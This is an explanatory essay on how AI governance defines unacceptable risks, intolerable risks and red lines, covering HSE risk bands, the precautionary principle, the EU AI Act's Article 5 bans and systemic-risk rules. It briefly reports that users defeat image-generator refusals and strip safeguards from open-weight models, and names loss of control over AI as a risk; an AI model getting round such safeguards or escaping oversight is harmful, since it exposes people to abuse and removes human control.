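# How AI governance defines unacceptable risks, intolerable risks and red lines

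## What makes a risk unacceptable, intolerable or a red line

Most rules about artificial intelligence (AI) tell people how to manage a risk, for example by testing the system, keeping records or putting a human in charge of the decision. A few rules exclude something outright. What they exclude is usually called an "unacceptable risk", an "intolerable risk" or a "red line", and each term belongs to a different instrument.

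"Unacceptable risk" is the top tier of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. The bans are binding law and have applied to companies and public authorities since February 2025.

The term "intolerable risk" comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its most capable models and at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. More companies had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are voluntary, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing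 Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed them at the time but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

"Red line" is an old diplomatic phrase. Its most prominent recent use in AI governance is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, urging governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. The call is not binding, and its organisers endorse no specific red lines, leaving scientists and diplomats to decide them.

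The terms "unacceptable risk", "intolerable risk" and "red line" do not reliably refer to different ideas. The signatories of the Global Call want red lines to prevent "unacceptable" risks, and British safety regulators use "unacceptable" and "intolerable" to mean the same thing. It is more useful to compare the reasons people give for ruling something out. Three reasons recur, and they require quite different evidence.

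### Three grounds

Sometimes the objection is that an act wrongs someone, whatever its consequences. Suppose a landlord hides a camera in a tenant's bathroom. The tenant never finds out, nobody watches the recording, and the disk fails a week later. The landlord has still wronged the tenant. The likelihood of harm is beside the point, and storing the footage more securely would not answer the complaint. Much of the case against social scoring by governments is likewise an objection to the treatment itself, regardless of its effects. This kind of objection leaves open whether the prohibition has exceptions. Many people who condemn the landlord would let police with a warrant hide a camera in a suspect's flat.

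Sometimes a risk is unacceptable because its probability and severity, taken together, exceed a limit. The law forbids drink-driving, even though most drunk drivers get home, because the chance of a serious crash is too high, and a driver who was over the limit can't use a safe arrival as a defence. Applying such a limit requires a measurement of the risk, or at least an estimate. It also permits risks below the limit, so a driver just under the legal level of alcohol may drive despite being a little more dangerous than a sober one.

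Sometimes an outcome is so bad that people think they must avoid it even though nobody can say how probable it is. For example, householders insure their homes against fire because the premium is small and an uninsured fire would ruin them, though few could give the odds of their own house burning down this year.

More than one ground can apply to the same thing, but when only one does, it matters which, because that determines what evidence would be a reason to revisit the rule. New evidence that crashes are rarer than people thought is a reason to revisit a drink-driving limit. The rule about bathroom cameras doesn't depend on how often they lead to further harm, so similar evidence would be no reason to revisit it.

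### The Health and Safety Executive's bands

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published an unusually explicit account of what it means for a risk to exceed a limit. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) takes a scheme that HSE first set out for nuclear power stations in 1988 and applies it to all workplace hazards.

HSE sorts risks into three bands. The top band is the unacceptable region, where HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can change it to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow the activity. The middle band is the tolerable region, where people put up with a risk to get a benefit, provided that the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The bottom band is the broadly acceptable region, where risks are about as small as those people ignore in daily life, and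 the regulator does not usually ask the operator to do more. HSE uses "tolerable" to mean that society is willing to live with a risk in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly, and insists that this is different from "acceptable".

For the risk of death to an individual, HSE put numbers on the boundaries:

| Boundary | Who bears the risk | Risk of death per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable / tolerable | Workers | 1 in 1,000 |
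| Unacceptable / tolerable | Members of the public on whom others impose the risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable / broadly acceptable | Both | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The lower boundary, one in a million a year, comes from a comparison with the ordinary risk of dying. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year, so a hazard at the boundary increases that risk by about one part in 10,000.

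In the middle band, "reasonably practicable" means that an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for sites where a major accident could happen, gives enough figures to work an example. Suppose that ten workers each face a 1-in-2,000 chance of death a year, and that a new barrier would cut this to 1 in 10,000 for twenty years. On average, the barrier would prevent 10 × (0.0005 − 0.0001) × 20 = 0.08 deaths. At the 2008 value of about £1.65 million for preventing one death, the benefit is worth £132,000. For risks close to the intolerable limit, the guide mentions a suggested upper limit of 10 on the number by which the benefit is multiplied before it is compared with the cost. With a multiplier of 10, the operator would have to install the barrier even if it cost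 £1.3 million.

Above the limit, this arithmetic no longer applies. According to the same guide, the operator must reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost". HSE bases this on equity, holding that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Supplying cheap electricity to millions does not justify exposing one fitter to a 1-in-200 chance of death each year. So even the most numerical of the three grounds includes a moral claim about what is owed to each individual, and the number specifies only how much protection that is.

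In practice, HSE seldom decides by these numbers, and it concedes that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in farming, forestry and related work, among the most dangerous in Britain, was 1 in 12,984, about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. Gas in the home killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, which is within the broadly acceptable band, but HSE still stepped up enforcement because people were angry at landlords who skipped cheap safety checks and left their tenants, often young people, to bear the danger.

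British law bans making or using 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that passes readily into the air, because HSE could not find a control it trusted to work. It also bans employers from having under-18s work in lead smelting, because the public's ethical objection counted for more than any estimate of the risk. HSE does not use the 1-in-1,000 figure to explain either of these outright bans.

HSE could check its figures against a long record of accidents, but some dangers have no such record, as HSE recognised. It wrote that society also refuses some risks because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Refusing a risk on those grounds is different from setting a limit on annual deaths and needs its own justification.

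### Gardiner's principle

The best-known defence is the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's 2006 article "A Core Precautionary Principle". The precautionary principle, in its many versions, is roughly the idea that people should act against serious threats without waiting for scientific certainty. Its critics call it empty or extreme. Gardiner responded by restricting it to cases where a particular decision rule makes sense.

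The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst case is best. As general advice, it is bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates this with two options. The first yields a value of 7 in the better scenario and 6 in the worse one, while the second yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, since 6 is more than 5. If the better scenario had a probability of 99%, that choice would mean giving up an expected value of 14.9 for one of 6.99.

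John Rawls, the political philosopher, had argued that maximin is nonetheless rational in special circumstances, and Gardiner built his "Rawlsian core precautionary principle" from those circumstances. It applies when four conditions hold:

1. The decision-makers do not know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have only very insecure knowledge of them.
2. They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
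3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes in question are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The householder passes on every count. The odds are obscure, the saved premium matters little, ruin is unacceptable, and houses do burn down.

The third condition of Gardiner's principle already includes the word "unacceptable". The principle can therefore guide a decision once someone has judged which outcomes are unacceptable, but it contains no test for making that judgement. Gardiner (2004) considered a proposed ceiling of 2°C of warming, meant to protect the West Antarctic ice sheet, and found that it would justify prompt cuts in emissions "on the assumption that these outcomes are unacceptable". The assumption is plausible, but the argument depends heavily on it. Gardiner thinks that many critics of precaution are really disputing whether the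 conditions hold in a given case, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the question of which outcomes are unacceptable as an example of such a dispute.

Jonathan Aldred's partial solution, also described there, is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. This would explain why the decision-makers care so little about gains. It clarifies what "unacceptable" means, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes qualify, whether a thousand deaths, a million, or the permanent loss of self-government with no deaths.

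Other critics doubt that the principle fits real choices. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, by Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), points out that Rawls's conditions belong to a thought experiment with one decision-maker and two well-defined options, only one of which can end in disaster. Climate change involves many governments with vague options, and the precautions may carry catastrophic risks of their own. If they do, comparing worst cases no longer gives an easy answer, and decision-makers have to weigh one risk against another. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) attacks the principle more directly, arguing that a handful of diverse practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single principle does.

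These objections also apply to AI. The principle supports halting a line of AI development only if the worst outcome of halting is tolerable. Someone who believes that a halt would hand the technology to a more reckless developer will deny that it is, and so can accept the principle but still reject the red line.

### Conditional limits and limits on capability

A limit based on any of these grounds can be firm or soft, depending on its wording. The Seoul companies promised to state when a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable. A mitigation is a safeguard, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, so the limit applies to the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Under wording like this, a company may release a model with enough knowledge to help a novice make a pathogen, provided the safeguards are good enough. The promise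 to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" applies only when the safeguards are inadequate.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". But Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the Seoul commitments as an agreement to set "red lines", meaning points at which development would be unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". People who call for red lines can therefore disagree about whether a model with adequate safeguards may cross one.

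An "unconditional" limit may be one that holds whatever the benefit, or one that holds whatever the safeguards. HSE's upper limit holds whatever the benefit, but an operator can bring an activity within it by making the activity safer. The rule against the landlord's camera holds regardless of both benefits and safeguards.

Wording can hide whether a limit is absolute or conditional. One of the Global Call's examples is a ban on weapons that kill "without meaningful human control", which looks absolute but also permits weapons that have such control. Almost any conditional limit can be rewritten this way, as an unconditional limit on something narrower. Whether an outsider can check the condition matters more. No test settles whether a mitigation is "adequate" in the way a breathalyser settles whether a driver is over the limit.

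Some red lines restrict what people may do with AI (use red lines), and others restrict what an AI system may do or be able to do (behaviour red lines). *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, gives an example of each. A use red line would forbid people to use AI for mass surveillance in public places, without changing what the software can do. A behaviour red line would require developers to build systems that will not conduct such surveillance even when a user orders it.

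A use red line binds whoever deploys or operates the system, and an authority can usually enforce it only after somebody has broken it. A behaviour red line binds the developer, who has to show before release that the system will stay within it. According to the post, developers of current language models probably cannot show this, because the models are opaque and people often find prompts that defeat their safeguards. The post argues that developers should then change their designs so that they can, much as a nuclear operator must prove a very low chance of failure before starting the reactor.

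"Behaviour" covers both what a model can do and what it actually does. A model that can explain how to culture a pathogen but reliably refuses to would satisfy a limit on its actions but breach a limit on its capabilities. The stricter limit, on capabilities, makes sense if one expects refusals to fail, or expects thieves to copy the model and strip out its safeguards. It also excludes more useful knowledge, because what would help an attacker is often what a vaccine researcher needs.

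### Four questions

Any definition can be compared with others by asking what it rules out, on what ground, with what exceptions and who decides. HSE's limit for workers, for example, rules out exposing a worker to a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for any large part of a working life, on the ground that probability and severity together exceed what anyone may impose on an individual. It allows exceptions for "fairly exceptional groups" and for emergencies, as when rescue crews briefly accept a danger that HSE would otherwise call intolerable. HSE adopted the figure as a guideline after years of dealing with employers, workers and the public, and its inspectors judge each workplace against it.

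## The AI practices the EU bans as an unacceptable risk

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, somewhat as HSE sorts hazards into bands. The bottom tier carries no duties. The second covers systems such as chatbots, which must be disclosed as AI. The third covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers must test them, document them and provide for human oversight. The EU defined the top tier, "unacceptable risk", by listing ten prohibited practices in Article 5(1), whereas HSE marked the edge of its top band with a number. A practice that isn't on the list is not an unacceptable risk under the Act, however dangerous it may be.

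*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, stresses that the list bans practices, not technologies. A company may sell facial recognition software, but with a few exceptions the police may not run it live on a shopping street. For nine of the ten practices, it is illegal to place the system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. These bans bind both the provider, who develops and supplies a system, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. The tenth ban, on live identification by the police, covers only use.

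Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and two since 2 December 2026. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) explain the first eight, and most of the examples below come from there. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the bans.

### The stated ground

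EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the lawmakers give their reasons. *Recital 28* gives the reason for Article 5. AI can provide powerful tools for "manipulative, exploitative and social control practices", which contradict the Union's values, including human dignity, freedom, equality and democracy. They also contradict rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including non-discrimination, data protection, privacy and the rights of the child. The guidelines add other rights, such as freedom of assembly and the presumption of innocence. People may stay away from a demonstration if they know the police can identify everyone there, and predicting that someone will commit a crime is hard to reconcile with presuming them innocent.

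According to the European Commission, the practices violate rights "by their inherent nature", and the recital cites no probabilities or death tolls. The objection to the landlord's hidden camera has the same basis. This reasoning fits most of the individual bans, but not the two against manipulation and exploitation, which depend on harm.

### Manipulation and exploitation

Point (a) bans manipulative AI, but only when all of the following hold:

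1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

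A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone meets all four conditions. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking might well meet three of them, but it does not meet the condition of significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is not severe enough.

Point (b) bans systems that exploit people's weaknesses due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Again, the system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines' example is a talking toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing the furniture. The ban does not cover a bank that considers a customer's age or poverty to offer suitable and lawful credit.

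According to *Recital 29*, on the European Commission's site, "significant harm" means sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. This test leaves much manipulation outside Article 5. If a subliminal image gets someone to buy a chocolate bar they didn't want, the seller has bypassed their judgement, which seems to be the wrong that recital 28 describes. But the purchase doesn't cause significant harm, so Article 5 does not prohibit the advertisement, though other EU law may.

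The other eight bans contain no such test. An employer who uses AI to read workers' emotions from their faces cannot defend the practice by showing that it harmed no one.

### Scoring people and predicting crimes

Point (c) covers social scoring, which means evaluating or classifying people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or their known or inferred personal characteristics. Such scoring is banned only if it leads to worse treatment that either occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

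A tax authority that uses AI to choose which returns to inspect may consider income and property. If it also uses data on people's social habits or internet connections, and singles some of them out as a result, it falls under the ban. The ban does not cover a car insurer that raises the premium of a driver whose on-board device records speeding, provided that the increase is proportionate to the risk, because both the data and the consequence concern driving. The ban applies to companies as well as governments. It has no list of exceptions, but words like "unrelated" and "unjustified" also limit its scope, and someone has to decide in each case whether they apply.

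Point (d) bans AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. A police force breaks this rule if it uses AI to flag possible terrorists from their age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. It also generally does not cover software that predicts where burglaries will happen, because those predictions are about places, not individuals.

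Because the ban covers predictions based "solely" on profiling, a police force can fall outside it by adding some evidence of actual conduct, even if the prediction still rests mostly on the profile. The authorities and, eventually, the courts will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Faces, voices and feelings

Three bans concern biometric data, meaning data about people's bodies or bodily behaviour, such as faces, voices and gait.

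The simplest prohibition is point (e), which bans building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. It has no exceptions. It most obviously covers a company that collects social media photographs, converts each face into a numerical code and sells searches of the resulting database. Clearview AI did this, and the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Point (e) does not cover a developer who scrapes faces to train a generator of fictitious people, because the product does not identify anyone, but the GDPR may still apply.

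Point (f) bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The guidelines limit this to inference from biometric data, so the ban does not cover software that judges the mood of an employee's emails. A call centre may not use voice analysis to detect anger in its staff, but it may use the same software to detect anger in its customers. This distinction makes more sense as a rule about power than as a rule against reading people's feelings without their permission, since workers and pupils cannot easily leave. The Commission also interprets the safety exception narrowly, so an employer may not use it to monitor stress or burnout in general.

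Point (g) bans the use of biometric data to sort individuals by their supposed race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. For example, it bans a system that guesses the politics of social media users from their photographs to send them political messages. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, for instance to check that a training set includes enough people of each skin colour. It also does not cover sorting patients by skin or eye colour for a medical diagnosis, because colour is not one of the listed traits.

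### Live identification by the police

Point (h) was the most contested ban and has by far the longest exceptions. It prohibits the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, which in practice means scanning passers-by and comparing each face with a watchlist immediately or after a short delay. Searching last week's recordings for a suspect's face falls in the high-risk tier instead, because the identification isn't live. The ban also doesn't cover checking that a traveller matches their passport photograph, which doesn't count as identification in this sense.

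The police may nonetheless scan live where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of crime, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, where the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

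A shoplifter is therefore safe from live scanning and a murder suspect is not.

Even then, the police may scan only if their country has passed a law permitting it, because Article 5 leaves it to member states to create these exceptions. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may start first, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours and, if refused, must stop and delete the data. No one may make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because the system produced a match.

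This is a different sort of rule from the ban on scraping faces. It resembles the warrant for a camera in a suspect's flat.

### Intimate images and child sexual abuse material

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added points (ba) and (bb). The European Parliament and Council adopted it in July 2026, and most of it concerns delays and simpler procedures.

Point (ba) covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The person must consent to the generation itself, so agreeing to pose nude does not count as agreeing to a synthetic version. Point (bb) covers AI that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material. The child depicted need not be identifiable or even real. INHOPE, a network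 of hotlines that get such material removed, notes in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that AI can now produce it without starting from a photograph of a child.

Both bans apply to providers in two situations. The first is when the system is meant to generate the material, as with a "nudifier" app that undresses people in photographs. The second is when the system has a wider purpose, but generating the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse. This could include a general image generator that undresses people on request. Deployers violate the bans only if they use a system in order to produce such material, so generating a nude image by accident is not a violation.

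The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December 2026 and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so for now the best examples are in the recitals. Point (ba) does not cover virtual fitting rooms that show no intimate parts, cartoonish figures, or nudes that don't depict an identifiable person. It also does not cover increasing the contrast of an existing intimate picture, because that exposes nothing more. Doctors may in some cases use AI to depict an unconscious patient's body for diagnosis or treatment. The exceptions to point (bb) follow national criminal law, which may, for example, let the police generate the banned material for an investigation or let testers check whether a model will produce it.

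These bans come closer than the rest of Article 5 to a behaviour red line, but they don't limit capability. Under the recitals, providers may still develop a model with the technical ability to generate such images. Unlike the ban on scraping faces, these bans also allow some residual risk, because safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output.

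A ban on every image generator that can produce sexualised deepfakes would outlaw general image generators, even those with safeguards. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026), a German guide to the new rules, reports that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude images of people, but that users can get around the blocks. Models whose weights anyone can download are harder to control, because users can remove the safeguards. According to Koever, the rules treat anyone who deliberately does this to an open model as responsible for a new system. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, had warned against holding the original developers responsible for every conceivable misuse by others.

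The ban also leaves out some of the people and businesses involved. The Act does not apply to people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A pupil who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photograph for fun is therefore not a deployer and can be held liable only under criminal or civil law, while the app's provider remains liable under the Act. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, 46 women and four men, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. "Associated" includes leftover search results for pages that may never have held an image. Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time. In addition, 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifier next to their biography or portrait.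 These pages may not supply any AI system themselves, and Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the rules to such sites.

### Exempt users, fines and enforcers

The Act, including Article 5, does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. An intelligence agency that builds its own face database from scraped photographs therefore does not breach point (e). Because the exemption requires the purpose to be exclusive, a company that sells the same identification system to an intelligence agency and to the police has to comply, as FPF points out.

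The Act also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. FPF finds this exemption in tension with the Commission's guidelines, which treat some in-house development as "putting into service", an activity the Act covers.

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, the limit is whichever figure is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Many nudifier companies are small. One with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000, although authorities can also order its product off the market. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so the police, the main target of point (h), may face no fine in some countries.

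Most of the enforcement falls to national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that removes unsafe products from sale. Germany's is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which according to Koever has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the Act. Ireland's government planned to divide enforcement of the bans among several regulators, with the central bank responsible for financial firms and the Workplace Relations Commission for emotion recognition at work.

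The 2026 amendments made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of most systems embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office therefore supervises a chatbot such as Grok, which is part of the social network X. When national authorities ask the Office to act on one of these systems, it has four months to say whether it will.

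Authorities have been able to punish breaches since 2 August 2025. About a year after the first bans took effect, FPF found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. The first visible move on nudifiers came on the day the new bans began to apply, but it was made under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta about the availability of such apps, but no proceedings under the AI Act. Few people outside the authorities can tell whether the lack of action under Article 5 is because companies are complying or because regulators are still hiring. Article 5 may also have kept some products from being launched, which would leave no record.

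### How the list was made

The idea of listing unacceptable uses of AI is older than the Act. In 2018 the Commission appointed a group of 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. It asked two of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the machine-learning researcher Urs Bergmann, to draft "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. *Ethics washing made in Europe*, a 2019 newspaper article by Metzinger, gives his account of what followed. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. The group's chair, a former Nokia executive, gently asked whether they could drop the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document then insisted on dropping "red lines" too, and the published guidelines use the term "critical concerns" instead.

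Metzinger was a disappointed participant, and other members may remember what happened differently, but the wording did change. Later in 2019, the same group went on to recommend a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals.

Article 5 bans only one of Metzinger's three examples, social scoring. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes defence. Article 5 also does not list AI that escapes human control, which EU law addresses, if at all, through separate rules on the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models.

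The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act banned four practices: manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by the police, with exceptions for the last. In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament voted to remove all the exceptions for live identification and to add bans on scraping faces, sorting people by sensitive traits, much predictive policing, and emotion recognition by employers, schools, police and border guards.

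National governments, whose police forces would lose the tools, resisted. The two sides settled in December 2023 after negotiations that ran for most of three days. Parliament got its ban on scraping facial images and narrower versions of most of the other bans it wanted. Governments got their exceptions for live identification, and police and border guards can still use emotion recognition. The decision to ban emotion recognition for workers but not for asylum seekers therefore resulted from bargaining, and recital 28 does not explain it.

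The 2026 additions were much quicker. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal in November 2025 did not change the list of bans. At the start of 2026, Grok users generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Nudifier apps had been causing scandals for years, but Koever says Grok drew the most public attention. Several political groups and governments proposed a ban, and Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish member who steered the Omnibus through Parliament, with leading the effort. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The package also postponed other parts of the Act, so the abstentions are weak evidence of opinion on nudifiers.

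Article 5 therefore lists the practices that a majority could agree to condemn at particular moments. Criminal codes grow in much the same way, so this doesn't make the bans arbitrary. But a practice's absence from the list is poor evidence that anyone judged it acceptable.

### Whether rights belong in the language of risk

Some scholars think the phrase "unacceptable risk" misdescribes what the EU bans. A risk is something that may or may not happen. When a call centre analyses its workers' voices for anger, the violation has already happened, so it makes little sense to ask how likely it is.

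In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that the choice of vocabulary matters because risk regulation carries over practices from the fields where it developed. Regulators who use it tend to try to fix a technology instead of asking whether people should use it at all. It works well for harms that can be counted but poorly for harms such as humiliation. It can also make political choices look technical, and it usually does nothing to compensate the injured.

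*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Carsten Orwat and colleagues, argues that the AI Act leaves many value judgments to unelected companies and technical standards bodies. Dignity, privacy and fairness each have several defensible meanings, so anyone who assesses a "risk to dignity" has to pick one and then decide how much of the risk is acceptable.

These are good objections to the high-risk tier, but they have much less force against most of Article 5. There the legislature itself decided in public what to ban, and fixing a system's flaws does not lift the ban. For example, a city cannot lawfully deny people housing because of their behaviour on social media, however accurate its scores are. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) interprets "unacceptable risk" as covering practices that nobody can use without risking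 fundamental rights. On that reading, "risk" is mainly a label for the tier, and replacing it with "wrong" would not change what is illegal. Kaminski's point about compensation still applies, because fines go to the state and Article 5 contains no right to damages. People can still complain to the authorities, go to court and bring any claims that national law gives them.

The label "unacceptable risk" is more of a problem in the bans that do contain a risk test. Point (a) does not protect someone whom an AI system manipulates without significant harm, although their autonomy has suffered as much as anyone's. Point (ba), the rule on image generators, goes further. A provider may comply if its safeguards stop nearly every attempt, even though an image that gets through still fully violates the woman it shows, and the rule itself treats such an image as a wrong to her.

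That can be defended. The person who set out to make the picture wronged her deliberately, while the provider only failed to stop them, and it is normal to judge such failures by how much care someone took. A rule that no such image may ever emerge would probably ban every capable image generator. But on this defence, the ban is a limit on risk for providers, with all the measurement problems that Orwat and colleagues describe. Somebody will have to decide how low the risk must be to satisfy "sufficiently reduce", and the Act gives no figure.

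### Whether the exceptions hollow out the bans

European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, and other campaigners had wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public. They object to the final text partly because a police force allowed to scan crowds for a murder suspect needs cameras, software and a watchlist, and once it has them, extending their use is easy. The exceptions also suit the people the bans should restrain, since governments negotiated them on behalf of their own police.

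The reply is that the exceptions are narrow and come with a procedure. The police may not scan at all in a country that has passed no law allowing it. Where there is a law, they must show a court or an independent authority that scanning is strictly necessary for a named purpose. Most rights in Europe work this way. The police may search a home with a warrant, for example, and few people conclude that this makes privacy at home meaningless. The analogy holds if courts refuse weak applications, but not if they approve nearly everything. The annual reports that national authorities must send to the Commission should help to show which is happening.

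The objection is stronger against uses that the bans don't cover. An employer may not use AI to scan a clerk's face for signs of boredom, but border authorities may use it to look for signs that an asylum seeker is lying, even though the asylum seeker is surely less able to refuse. The Act does not apply to secret services, so they need no exception to point (h). No judge reviews these uses under Article 5.

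Defenders answer that the law still covers most systems that escape a ban. The GDPR and its counterpart for the police continue to apply, and FPF notes that most systems within an exception to Article 5 count as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and oversight. The Act does not cover national security, but elsewhere the defenders are right about how it should eventually work. However, the same Omnibus that banned nudifiers postponed the high-risk duties, which will not apply to systems such as the lie detector at the border until 2 December 2027.

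## How EU law treats catastrophic risk from general-purpose models

No ban in Article 5 mentions engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control. A company could release a model that helps a novice make a pathogen and still not engage in any of the ten prohibited practices.

This is partly because Article 5 bans practices, and hardly anyone would openly market AI for starting a pandemic. The danger comes from general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A model that can explain to a medical student how viruses infect cells can explain the same thing to a terrorist. Loss of control may involve no forbidden purpose, because nobody wants the outcome. Another reason is that the Commission proposed its first list of bans more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models later, during the negotiations.

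Those rules use the term "systemic risks" for the largest dangers. A Commission press release quoted by ASIS International, a security industry association, lists lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model as examples. Providers must "assess and mitigate" these risks.

### Which models the rules cover

The legal definition is in Article 3(65), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces. A systemic risk meets three conditions:

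- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example through the products that other companies build on a model.

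The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers more than catastrophe. A model that spread discrimination through thousands of products could qualify even if it killed no one. But the definition applies only to general-purpose models, so a specialised model that designs proteins may fall outside these rules even if it could help someone make a weapon.

A model has "high-impact capabilities" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to measure before a model exists, so the Act uses the amount of computation as a proxy. As the law firm Steptoe explains, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or elementary calculations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion calculations a second, would reach that threshold in about 12 days. The Commission can also designate a model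 below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Models with open weights are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The threshold of 10^25 operations is not a limit like HSE's. Above it, a provider acquires duties, but no amount of computation is illegal.

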